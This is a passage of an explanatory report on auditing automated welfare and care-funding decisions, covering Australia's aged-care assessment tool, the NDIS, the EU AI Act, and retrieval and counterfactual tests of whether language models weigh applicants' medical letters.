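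Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even when a human made the decision using the system's output, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The article is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, and an agency could argue that it owes no explanation until they apply. Neither article covers a formula that only carries out rules people wrote, because the Act does not treat such software as AI.

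### A proposed right to test the system

None of these laws clearly entitles an applicant to rerun her own case with changes. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposed such a right. It would apply whenever an algorithm played a material part in a decision against an applicant, who would have 30 days to request access. She could then submit altered versions of her application to a test copy of the system up to 50 times. She would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her percentile rank, but not the model's internal workings.

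In Stewart's worked example, Maria, aged 58, applies for a senior engineering job, and screening software scores her at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. The score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, to 0.58 when she instead changes her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon, and to 0.69 when she instead replaces older programming terms with newer ones. She can use these results to appeal, and the employer must justify the differences. The last would be easier to justify, since the newer terms describe different technologies and might reflect different skills. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should not affect the score, and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

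The organisation would have to run these tests on the model version that made the decision, even if it had since updated the model. If it had not kept that version, a presumption would favour the person appealing, as happens in some courts when a party loses evidence it should have preserved.

The proposal would need changing to suit free-text evidence. Most of its grounds for appeal require the result to change a lot when someone alters a detail that should not matter, such as a name. Ms A might have the opposite complaint, that her score stayed the same when she removed her neurologist's letter. Stewart also does not say whether benefits decisions would qualify for full access, as decisions about healthcare, housing and employment would.

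To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. The figures do not show that access caused the success, because lawyers may pursue only strong cases and drop weak ones after seeing the evidence. Stewart acknowledges this and argues for the right on grounds of fairness. One researcher classified all the cases, sometimes inconsistently. For example, the main text treats a dispute over LinkedIn salaries as one with access, but the case list records no access.

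### Trade secrets, gaming, privacy and cost

Suppliers often object that testing would expose trade secrets. Stewart replies that the test copy reveals only how the system behaves. If an auditor needs the formula itself, a court can supervise access. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to a court or data protection authority to assess, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. English judges can restrict documents to a named group, known as a confidentiality ring. In 2019 Sales also raised the possibility of sending the code to a neutral expert who would report to the court. Supervision can be slow. In the Austrian case, more than five years passed between the first court ruling in the woman's favour and the EU judgment.

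Applicants might also use the tests to learn what to write. Maria's first change took her past the threshold, and someone four points short of a funding level could search for a phrase worth four points. Stewart argues that 50 attempts would explore less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system, but a dishonest applicant does not need to explore the whole system. Stewart also argues that American housing groups have used matched applicants to detect discrimination since 1968 without widespread gaming. An agency could reduce the risk by letting applicants remove documents already on file but not write new ones. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests.

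Organisations could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the live system. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud by carmakers and suggests unannounced tests by regulators.

Privacy becomes a problem when checking one result requires other people's data, as with the list of scores the Vienna expert requested. As with trade secrets, the EU court's solution was to have the company give the data to the court or authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. Ms A's medical records need protection too, so rerunning her case on the agency's own computers is safer than sending her file to an outside tester.

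Stewart estimates that testing would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. The estimate draws on American credit reporting, where about 4% of consumers dispute an entry each year and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. Correcting a credit record is probably much simpler than rerunning an old model on a medical file, so the true figure could be higher. In *Eisai*, the Court of Appeal said that judges should be very slow to let administrative burdens of this kind prevent disclosure.

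An agency that runs its own model can fairly easily keep old versions with standard software, but one that rents a language model from a supplier may lose a version when the supplier withdraws it. The rental contract should therefore require the supplier to keep each version available at least until the time for appeals has passed. An applicant who suspects that the agency ignored her letter should write to the agency as soon as the decision arrives and ask it to preserve the model version, the prompt and the input from her case.

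## Tracing whether the text reaches the part that decides

An auditor with a case's records can often find out, without running experiments, whether a letter reached the deciding component. If the letter never arrived, there is no point in measuring how much weight it received.

### Following one letter

The auditor starts at the end of the decision pipeline and lists every input to the component that makes the decision. For a formula, these are the variables in the code, and for a language model, they are all the text the agency's software sent it, including the instructions, the form answers and any passages from documents. Manuals and flowcharts are a poor substitute for this list. The auditor also notes each input's source and when it could last have changed. A field called "medical summary", for example, may hold a code that a clerk picked from a menu.

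The auditor then follows one document forward from intake and saves a copy of what leaves each step. Comparing the last copy with the original shows what is missing, and the copies in between show where it was lost. Page and word counts catch large losses quickly. To catch smaller ones, somebody has to list the document's claims and look for each one. If the document makes six claims and the model's input contains two, the pipeline has lost four, though the log may still record the document as processed.

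Old cases often lack these copies. The auditor can instead create a test file for an invented applicant and include a harmless sentence that is easy to search for, such as "He keeps a green canoe called Petrel in the hallway." Searching for "Petrel" after each step shows how far the sentence got. It helps to put different sentences on the first page, on the last page, in an attachment and in handwriting, because the software may treat these differently. Another sentence should go somewhere that certainly reaches the deciding component, to prove that the search works. The test should run in a separate copy of the system so that no false information enters a real person's record. The planted sentences must not read like instructions to the model.

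A good retrieval program should discard a sentence about a canoe, since it has nothing to do with care. To test retrieval, the auditor needs to attach the marker to something relevant, such as "He fell at night beside the green canoe." If the system extracts the text into database fields, the words "green canoe" will be lost, so the auditor has to check whether any field records the fall.

One lost marker proves that the pipeline can lose text, but the auditor can't conclude much about other files from one marker that arrives. If the auditor tests 30 randomly chosen files and all 30 arrive intact, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 10%, because at that rate 30 files in a row would arrive intact about 4% of the time.

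### Scans, missing fields and cut-off text

Text extraction can fail completely without producing an error message. If a PDF contains only images of its pages, software that reads only embedded text extracts an empty string and marks the document as processed. An easy way to find these cases is to search the database for documents with several pages but almost no extracted words.

If the pipeline copies facts into fields, the auditor can check which field could hold each claim on the list from the letter. A general "other information" box can hold facts that have no field of their own, but this helps only if the deciding component takes that box as an input.

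Truncation means cutting off text that exceeds a limit. Suppose an agency's software sends a language model at most 6,000 words. The instructions take 500 and the form answers 1,500, which leaves 4,000 for documents. If an applicant's documents run to 5,200 words, the software drops the last 1,200. If it arranges them from oldest to newest, it drops the most recent letter. *Peko-Wallsend* suggests that the most recent material is the most serious for an agency to overlook. Truncation also tends to cut the end of a document, where doctors often put their conclusions. The auditor should test one file just below the limit and another just above it, with a marker in the final sentence of each.

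### The passage in fourteenth place

Retrieval can lose a passage even when every step works as designed. In another invented case, Mr B applies for home care, and the software splits his file into 80 passages of about 150 words each. In one, his daughter writes that she gives him insulin every evening and will move abroad in March. Nothing else in the file mentions the move. The software looks for passages that match the query "help needed with washing, dressing and meals" and sends the top 10 to a language model, which proposes a score.

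To rank the passages, the software converts the query and each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores how closely each passage's list matches the query's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. In Mr B's file, the tenth passage, the last one sent to the model, scores 0.62. The daughter's passage scores 0.58 and comes 14th, so the model receives none of it, even though the gap is small.

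This could be easy to miss in a log of documents, which will list the daughter's letter as retrieved if another part of it, about helping him dress, ranks fourth. The auditor therefore needs a log of passages, preferably with the ranking of all 80, not just the 10 retrieved.

Sending more evidence can make the problem worse. Suppose Mr B's file had 60 passages and his daughter's ranked ninth, inside the cut-off. He then added hospital records as further evidence that he needs help with washing. These produced 20 more passages, and five of them matched the query better than his daughter's, which fell to 14th. The model's input therefore no longer included his insulin problem.

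Raising the cut-off to 14 would include this passage, but the decisive passage in the next file might rank 30th. A separate query about who provides care now, and whether that will change, would probably work better. The agency could also skip retrieval for a file this size, since the 80 passages contain only about 12,000 words and current language models can process far more. The model would then receive the passage but might still not use it.

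To find out how often retrieval fails, clinicians can mark the decisive passage in a sample of old files before anyone looks at the rankings. If that passage ranks in the top 10 for 28 of 40 files, the system's recall at 10 is 70%, and the model decided the other 12 files without the most important evidence. Averages over all passages would hide this, because most passages in a file hardly matter.

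### When the formula has no place for the text

If the deciding component is a formula that does not take the text as input, the auditor can show without statistics that the text has no effect on the formula's result. The funding level can be written as L = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where the a's are the answers on the form. The letter is not one of the a's, so two people with the same answers get the same level whatever their letters contain. An experiment that found no effect would be less conclusive, because an effect might still appear in a case nobody tried.

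This conclusion depends on having the code that ran, since published rules may differ from it. It also applies only to the formula. An official might read the letter and change one of the answers, or replace the result afterwards, so the auditor has to check both routes before concluding that the letter could not have counted.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Both routes matter in Australian aged care, where the Integrated Assessment Tool sets funding levels for Support at Home, the national home-care programme. An assessor interviews the older person and enters answers in 13 sections. The tool also includes 11 established health tests, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*. An assessor who uses an offline form must later copy everything into the online portal, and information can be lost in the copying.

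According to the department's briefing notes, the algorithm works in three layers. It identifies what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

At a Senate hearing in 2026, Julia Atkinson, a senior official at the department, said it was "not practical" for the algorithm to take in the free-text fields. The Medical Republic reported that she also called the fields "not in any sense meaningless", because assessors use them to write a support plan once they know the funding level. Senator David Pocock asked how important the fields could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or priority. The two were talking about different decisions, since the notes can affect which services the plan recommends but not how much money is available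 to pay for them.

A neurologist's letter might still influence the funding level, but only if the assessor reads it before the interview and answers a question differently because of it. In February 2026 the Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, listed limited access to clinical information among the tool's continuing problems. Assessors also do about 24% of assessments by telephone, so they may not see things that would prompt them to ask for medical records.

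#### The ban on overrides

Assessors could override the algorithm during its trials. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove that power, and the ban took effect on 1 November 2025. Assessors may still depart from the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department explained that they cannot do so for continuing help at home because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level. The rules themselves, and not just departmental policy, therefore make the score decisive.

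The override button stayed in the software. An assessor who uses it gets a prompt to enter a reason, and the department said it would monitor overrides that did not fit its guidance. An auditor who saw the button, or found a few recorded reasons, could wrongly conclude that assessors were free to act on a doctor's letter.

The department defended the change by pointing out that it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data and mainly considered whether they could support a system working alongside human funding decisions. It did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, so its review offers little support for the override ban.

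#### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, another senior official, told senators that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs often received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approved home-care packages were at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and cited $4 billion in unspent package funds.

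Discretion is a plausible explanation for variation this large, but the figures do not show how much of the gap it caused, because some regions have older or sicker populations. Comparing people with the same answers in different regions would be a better test. The unspent money is also ambiguous, since some people may have been unable to find a care worker.

Even with the override removed, assessors' answers remain a source of inconsistency. The Council of Elders reported that uneven training was leading to different assessments with the new tool. According to an expert critique in Aged Care Insite, each of the 11 health tests has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Also according to the critique, no studies had examined how well the assessments predict people's later service use or outcomes.

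Even perfectly consistent answers can leave out free-text evidence. If two people give the same answers, but only one has a letter describing a danger that the questions miss, the algorithm gives both the same level. Whether that is fair depends on whether the letter describes a real difference in need, which the algorithm can't detect.

#### What the reviews can show

Older people have 28 days after receiving a funding decision to ask the department in writing to review their funding level. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests since November 2025 to review assessment organisations' decisions. It had finished 181 of these reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. A later count in the Aged Care Guide listed 92 decisions affirmed and 132 varied or set aside. In the same count, 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 were found to have no legal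 standing.

In the later figures, reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they either affirmed or altered, but only 24% of all requests in the four groups. Neither percentage is an error rate for the tool, because the government expected about half a million assessments that year, and the few hundred people who sought a review probably differ from those who did not. Some people may have accepted a wrong result because they were too ill to challenge it or did not know they could.

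An auditor also cannot tell from the numbers whether anyone's letter made a difference. If reviewers have to apply the same prescribed criteria, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but cannot add funding for a fact that the form has no place for. A review would be counted as "varied" whether it corrected a mistyped answer or acted on a specialist's report, so an auditor would need to know which answer changed in each successful case and which document prompted the change.

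#### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published the results of an investigation on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automation to recover supposed welfare debts. The commission had wanted agencies to explain automated decisions plainly, publish the rules and algorithms behind them and give people a way to seek review, and it had wanted a body to be responsible for checking such decisions. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reported that the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

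The Ombudsman did not test the accuracy of the tool's clinical results. The department replied that the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. But the Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Officials had already acknowledged that nobody had audited the final algorithm or consulted the public on it, as Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

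The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also acknowledged that the rules set out only the first two layers. They omit the third layer's regression equations, the statistical formulas that give each compounding factor a numerical weight. The two descriptions are compatible, because a formula can be simple enough for an expert to check but unavailable to anyone outside the department.

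After the department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, an auditor could start by looking for those equations and their weights. She could then enter the answers from a decided case and check whether the result matches the level in the decision letter. But she needs only a complete list of inputs to establish that the free-text notes do not count. The weights matter for other questions, such as how much a changed answer about mobility would have helped.

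#### Attempts to restore human judgment

In July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore human overrides, according to *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) by the Australian Greens, who co-sponsored the bill. In October assessors still could not override results, and the Ombudsman recommended legislation to let them substitute a decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but did not adopt this one.

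Instead, it plans an escalation route, due to start on 11 January 2027, for people whose complex conditions the tool cannot properly assess. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable, a departmental delegate can accept that advice and allow what the aged care minister, Sam Rae, called "an alternate clinically informed approach". A person conducts every assessment interview, and Rae argued that this meant there had always been human oversight. But after the interview, nobody has been able to change the funding level because of a letter.

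Under the new route, a letter could have some effect. An assessor who reads a neurologist's report might conclude that the tool is unsuitable, and the delegate might then agree. The route would not help someone with an ordinary condition and one important fact that the form misses, unless officials interpret "complex" broadly. An auditor will need to check whether delegates receive the supporting documents with the assessor's advice, and how often they reject that advice. The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

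### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme also plans to use computer-guided tools to generate people's budgets after assessing their support needs, according to Davy. The planned assessment is the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). In September 2026, the algorithm that was to determine the funding had not been validated or approved by the country's medical-device regulator, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* pointed out that the government had not published the weights either.

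How a specialist's report can legally affect a person's budget depends on which planning provisions apply. The scheme's original 2013 legislation required officials to consider relevant assessments of the participant when approving a plan, which gave such a report a clear way to influence the decision. Amendments in 2024 added a second type of plan, in which the budget is based on a report of a support-needs assessment. For these plans, a letter from a treating doctor matters mainly if it influences the needs assessment or if the rules for calculating the budget provide for it separately.

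An auditor would therefore trace the doctor's letter twice, first into the needs assessment and then from the assessment into the budget. Suppose an assessor reads in the letter that a man has seizures about once a month and describes them accurately in her report, but the budget tool takes only her numerical ratings. If the seizures did not change a rating, no information about them reaches the tool. The report would be good evidence that the assessor considered the letter, but no evidence that it affected the budget.

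### A discretion missing from the software

Tracing inputs can miss a fault when the pipeline lacks a step that the law requires. This happened with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, under which unemployed people must complete set activities to keep their income support. A 2022 change in the law gave officials at Services Australia, the payments agency, more discretion over whether to cancel a payment, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Officials now had to consider the person's individual circumstances before cancelling, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

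Nobody added that step to the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. It cancelled 964 between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* notes that the employment department developed the legislation itself, so the department almost certainly knew about the change in the law.

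A job seeker could have had a letter on file explaining that she had been in hospital, but the software did not require an official to weigh it before the cancellation. An auditor who compared the software only with its original specification might have found every expected input in place and reported no fault. The auditor would find the mistake by comparing the list of steps with the current statute. Wherever the statute provides that officials "may" do something, or must consider someone's circumstances, the auditor should be able to identify the step where that happens and what the official can see at that point.

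The comparison needs repeating whenever the law or the software changes. In *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged all government agencies to keep testing whether automated decisions comply with the law. A simple test of this system would have been to run a made-up case through it, in which a job seeker met every condition for cancellation but had an obvious reason for leniency. If the software had cancelled her payment before an official saw the case, the agency would have known that no one was exercising the discretion the law allowed.

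## Changing the evidence and running the decision again

An auditor can use a counterfactual test to find out whether a letter that reaches a trained model affected the result. The auditor runs the same case again with one thing changed and checks whether the result changes.

The simplest test is to remove Ms A's letter and score her file again. But the score might drop by chance or because the file is shorter, or it might stay the same because another document also mentions her falls. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs to score several versions of the file many times each.

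### Preparing the test

Once the auditor has access to a copy of the system, she changes only the letter and keeps the model version, prompt, settings and other documents the same. The model's name is not enough to identify the version. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested language models on eligibility rules, found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of nested exceptions rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same name. An auditor who scored the original file in March and the edited file in April could mistake a change like this for the effect of the letter. Running all versions of the file in random order on the same day makes that mistake much less likely.

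If the pipeline uses retrieval, editing the letter can also change which other passages the model receives. The auditor can let retrieval run again, which tests the whole pipeline, or keep the other passages the same, which tests only the model. The choice matters a lot if the software retrieves similar past cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, had language models decide refund requests and similar claims after seeing three past cases. On 65 borderline claims, changing only the past cases' recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised one model's approval rate by about 42 percentage points.

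The auditor then writes down what each edit should do to the score. *JevOut* (2026) explains that researchers who test language software distinguish invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional tests, where it should move a particular way. Without a written prediction, the auditor can easily find a reason for almost any result. For example, when Yao and colleagues hid the recorded outcomes of past cases, cases with strong facts lowered the same model's approval rate by 26 points compared with cases with weak facts. The request may have looked worse beside the strong cases, but one might also have expected them to help the applicant.

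Next, she runs each version many times to measure random variation. If the settings remove randomness, every run may give the same score, and she can instead make trivial changes, such as a different date format, and measure how much the score moves. She should also count the runs that fail. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), one of the eight models gave no usable answer in about 25% of runs with neutral text but 18% with an emotional story. If the failed runs would have produced unusual decisions, comparing only the completed runs could show a difference that the story did not cause.

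### What each edit isolates

| Edit | Example from Ms A's file | What it isolates | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the neurologist's letter | The total effect of sending the letter | Lower |
| Placebo text | Replace it with an irrelevant letter of similar length and style | The content, as opposed to the presence of a letter | Lower, close to the score with no letter |
| Paraphrase | "She has had falls on getting out of bed after dark" | Dependence on exact wording | Unchanged |
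| Stronger or weaker fact | She falls "every night", or fell "once last year" | Sensitivity to how serious the fact is | Higher, or lower |
| Reversed fact | "She gets up at night without falling" | The meaning of the decisive sentence | Lower |
| Style only | The same facts in short, clumsy sentences | Sensitivity to how well someone writes | Unchanged |

Deleting evidence is the easiest edit to make, but besides removing the fact, it shortens the file and moves every later document forward. Order alone can affect the decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models judged legal disputes, and reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

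Placebo text is unrelated text that replaces a piece of evidence while keeping the length and order of the input roughly the same. Chun and Elkins used it to test whether hardship stories sway decisions that should follow fixed rules. In one scenario, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wanted to refinance a mortgage, but the lender required 680. The models received either a vivid story of hardship or a passage of similar length (within 10%) on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Across nine scenarios and about 14,600 responses, the approval rates for the two versions differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

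They also included a version in which the credit score rose to 700, as a positive control, meaning a change that should alter the decision if the test works. The models gave the right answer in 82% of these checks, so they were not just repeating the same decision whatever the file contained. The stories were designed to be irrelevant. In a real application, a story of hardship may contain evidence, and a model would be wrong to disregard it.

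The placebo has to be neutral as well as irrelevant. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text (a token is a word or part of a word) did not reduce a small model's accuracy, but adding a few sentences that contradicted the evidence removed most of that accuracy. Tone can matter too. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that all eight models it tested made less cautious choices more often after positive text than after negative text. A cheerful placebo letter about Ms A's holiday might therefore change her score even though it contains nothing about her care.

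Two kinds of placebo are useful, such as a letter from the clinic about parking and a neurologist's letter full of medical terms but with no facts about what help Ms A needs. If the medical placebo raises the score and the parking letter does not, the model is responding to the vocabulary.

The auditor could also use another applicant's letter, with the names removed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar test, in which researchers gave models evidence written for other claims. One small model still reached a verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it gave with the real evidence. A correct result therefore does not show that the model used the evidence in the file.

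*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) gives useful conditions for reversing a fact. The edit must change the claim instead of rewording it, keep the same kind of fact in a similar form, and leave a grammatical, plausible sentence. Stronger and weaker versions of a fact should go in the same place in the file, as in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), which inserted paired versions of a medical finding at the same point in each case. If Ms A's score rises steadily as her falls become more frequent, that is better evidence that the model weighs them than a single change would be.

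A change of style should not affect the score. If it does, applicants who write well, or can pay someone who does, will get more care for the same needs.

### Scoring Ms A's file 150 times

Suppose the auditor runs Ms A's file 50 times with the neurologist's letter, 50 times with placebo text and 50 times with no letter. Within each version, the scores have a standard deviation of 2, so a typical run is about two points from the average.

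| Version | Mean score | Share of runs expected to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist's letter | 48 | 16% |
| Placebo text | 47.5 | 11% |
| No letter | 46 | 2% |

The standard error measures how much a mean would vary if the auditor repeated the whole experiment. For 50 runs with a standard deviation of 2, it is 2/√50, or about 0.28. For the difference between two such means, it is √(2²/50 + 2²/50) = 0.4.

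Deleting the letter lowers the mean by 2 points, or 5 standard errors, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Replacing the letter with placebo text lowers the mean by only 0.5 points, or 1.25 standard errors. Even if the letter's content had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear in about one experiment in five.

The system therefore responds to the presence of a letter but not detectably to its content. An irrelevant letter would have earned Ms A 1.5 of the 2 points she got for her own. An auditor who only tested deleting the letter would have reported a clear effect and might have concluded that the model had taken account of her falls.

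The letter's content might still have a small effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the real letter and the placebo runs from about −0.3 to 1.3 points. To conclude that an effect is negligible, the auditor has to set a limit in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. Chun and Elkins set their limit at 3 percentage points either way, and their overall interval, −1.7 to 1.4, was within it. If Ms A's auditor had set a limit of one point, the result would be inconclusive.

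She would need about 250 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point. She should use several placebo letters instead of running one 250 times, since any single letter might have a peculiarity that affects the score. She could also test a stronger version of the real letter. If the score stayed near 48 when the letter said that Ms A fell every night and had broken her hip, it would be hard to argue that the model was weighing the falls.

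The last column of the table also shows that Ms A's level depended partly on luck, because the agency scored her only once. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in six with the real letter reaches 50, which is enough for Level 4. Averaging many runs would remove most of the luck, but with a mean of 48 she would then almost always get Level 3.

### Testing 200 files

Ms A's case cannot show how often the system disregards letters. To find out, the auditor takes a random sample of past files that include letters and asks experts to judge each file with and without its letter. The experts are not told what the system decided. Suppose they find 200 files in which the letter should raise the funding level. The auditor reruns those files without the letters, and the level does not change in any of them.

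The true rate of change might not be zero, because she could have missed rare cases. If deletion changed the level in a proportion p of all such files, the chance of seeing no changes in 200 files would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives approximately the same limit.

This would be strong evidence of a fault, because the experts had judged each letter important enough to raise the level. The scores would help the auditor identify the kind of fault. If the scores fell by a point or two in most files when the auditor removed the letter, the model used the letters but gave them too little weight. If the scores did not change, the letters probably had no influence. The agency might fix the first problem by retraining the model, but the second could come from a fault earlier in the pipeline.

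If some levels do change, the auditor has to allow for random variation. She can rerun the unedited files to see how often the level changes by itself. She can also use McNemar's test, which looks only at the files where the two versions gave different results. Call the number of files where deletion lowered the level b, and the number where it raised it c. If deletion had no effect, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

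χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose deletion lowered the level in 24 files and raised it in 9. The statistic is 14²/33, or about 5.9. Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the letters probably had an effect. The effect would still be far too small, because the experts thought all 200 levels should fall.

The auditor should also sample files in which the experts thought the letter deserved no weight. A system that added two points for any letter would change some levels in both samples, and an auditor who had only the first sample might mistake those changes for proper weighing.

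### How the test can mislead, and what to do about it

A threshold can hide a real effect, as it does for Ms A, so the auditor should record the score as well as the level. If the system reveals only the level, the auditor can use files close to a cut-off, or create such files by changing the answers on the form. Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that a model had approved in some but not all of four tries. Results from borderline files show that the text can matter, but they overstate how often it changes ordinary decisions.

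*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) shows how much the distance from a cut-off matters. Barach rescored people in a set of census records after neutralising their sex, race and age, and looked for decisions that changed. A measure that ignored the cut-off found these decisions less reliably than random guessing, while the size of the score change found them very reliably. The comparison favours the score change, because the same rescoring defined which decisions counted as changed.

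Deletion can also fail when two documents report the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Suppose Ms A's family doctor reports the falls as well, and the model gives 50 if at least one letter is present but 46 if neither is. Removing either letter alone leaves the score at 50, so an auditor who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She should group the documents that report the same fact and remove each group together. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten documents give 1,024 of them. Dividing the four points between the two letters requires a separate method.

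An assessor may have read the letter before filling in the form and recorded that Ms A needs help at night. Deleting the letter would then leave that answer and the score unchanged. The auditor should find out which answers came from the letter and change them back in the edited file. If the assessor cannot remember, someone who has not seen the letter could complete the form again. Barach met a similar difficulty, because education and other details that a fair system may use still carried some information about sex, race and age.

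Finally, editing a file may make it unnatural, which can itself affect the model's output. If Ms A's letter now says that she does not fall but a hospital record still describes a fracture from a fall at 3 a.m., the model may be responding to the contradiction. *DeVisE* (2025) found that edited clinical notes were less predictable to language models than the originals. The auditor should change every mention of the fact and have someone who knows the subject check the result.

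Language models can write the edits, but their work needs checking. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to edit medical questions slightly so that the correct answer became a specified alternative. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. Over half of the failed edits did not change the answer, and about a quarter changed more than necessary. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) used a second model to judge each edit and discarded any that still failed after one correction. An auditor who does this should report how many files she discarded, because those files may be the most complicated ones.

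She should also test an edit of similar size to an irrelevant detail. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) did this with images. Edits to details that a model had cited as reasons scored 66.7 out of 100 for their effect on its judgment, while visible edits to irrelevant details scored 49.1. Much of the apparent effect therefore came from editing the image, regardless of which detail changed.

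### Facts that models miss in long files

If replacing the real letter with placebo text does not change the decision, the model may have given the letter no weight or missed it among the other documents. The second explanation is more likely when the file is long.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could solve a school maths problem placed either in the middle or at the end of a long text, with 50 problems in each condition. When the surrounding text was 64,000 tokens of other problems with their solutions, one model's accuracy fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle. For three of the four newest models, accuracy at the two positions stayed within six points. All four lost 16 to 56 points of accuracy when the surrounding problems had no solutions.

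The models may have got problems in the middle wrong because they confused them with the surrounding ones. In the first five models tested, 76% of errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of errors at the end. Medical files may cause similar confusion, because they often contain several letters that resemble each other. However, these figures come from maths problems, so they do not show how often a model would miss a neurologist's letter.

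*General Decision Models* (2026) tested the use of evidence more directly, comparing two language models with Jev, a model that can only choose among set options, as a benefits system might. All three made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input. Jev's accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% on inputs of about 20,000, although the longer questions may also have been harder. In medicine, *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that models' decisions were less accurate when patient records were longer and the evidence needed was more complex.

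Summaries have the same weakness. *Gavel* (2026) had models summarise long legal case files and scored how well the summaries covered each type of information. The five best models scored above 0.6 out of 1 for basic details such as the filing date, but below 0.2 for related cases and settlements, which usually appear near the end of a file.

People without lawyers may suffer most from this, because they often bury important facts in a long story, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out. Mr B's daughter, for example, could easily mention her move abroad halfway through four pages about her father's life.

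An auditor can test for this by adding a second copy of the letter to the end of the file. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on inputs of 8,000 tokens, and repeating the problem at the end brought every model to within four points of its accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. If a second copy of Ms A's letter raises her score but a second copy of the placebo does not, the model was probably missing the first copy of her letter. If neither copy has any effect, the model may not use the information, regardless of where it appears.

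The form of the evidence matters as well as its position. *DeVisE* edited facts in clinical notes and checked whether models changed their predictions of death and length of hospital stay in the right direction. The models did so more often when the notes followed a template than when they kept their original wording. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that information about a source's history could have little effect on a model's judgment when it was part of a story, but more when the researchers restated it explicitly. An auditor could add the plain sentence "Ms A falls at night" to the end of the file. If this raises the score more than the letter does, the system is giving the fact less weight because it is in a letter.

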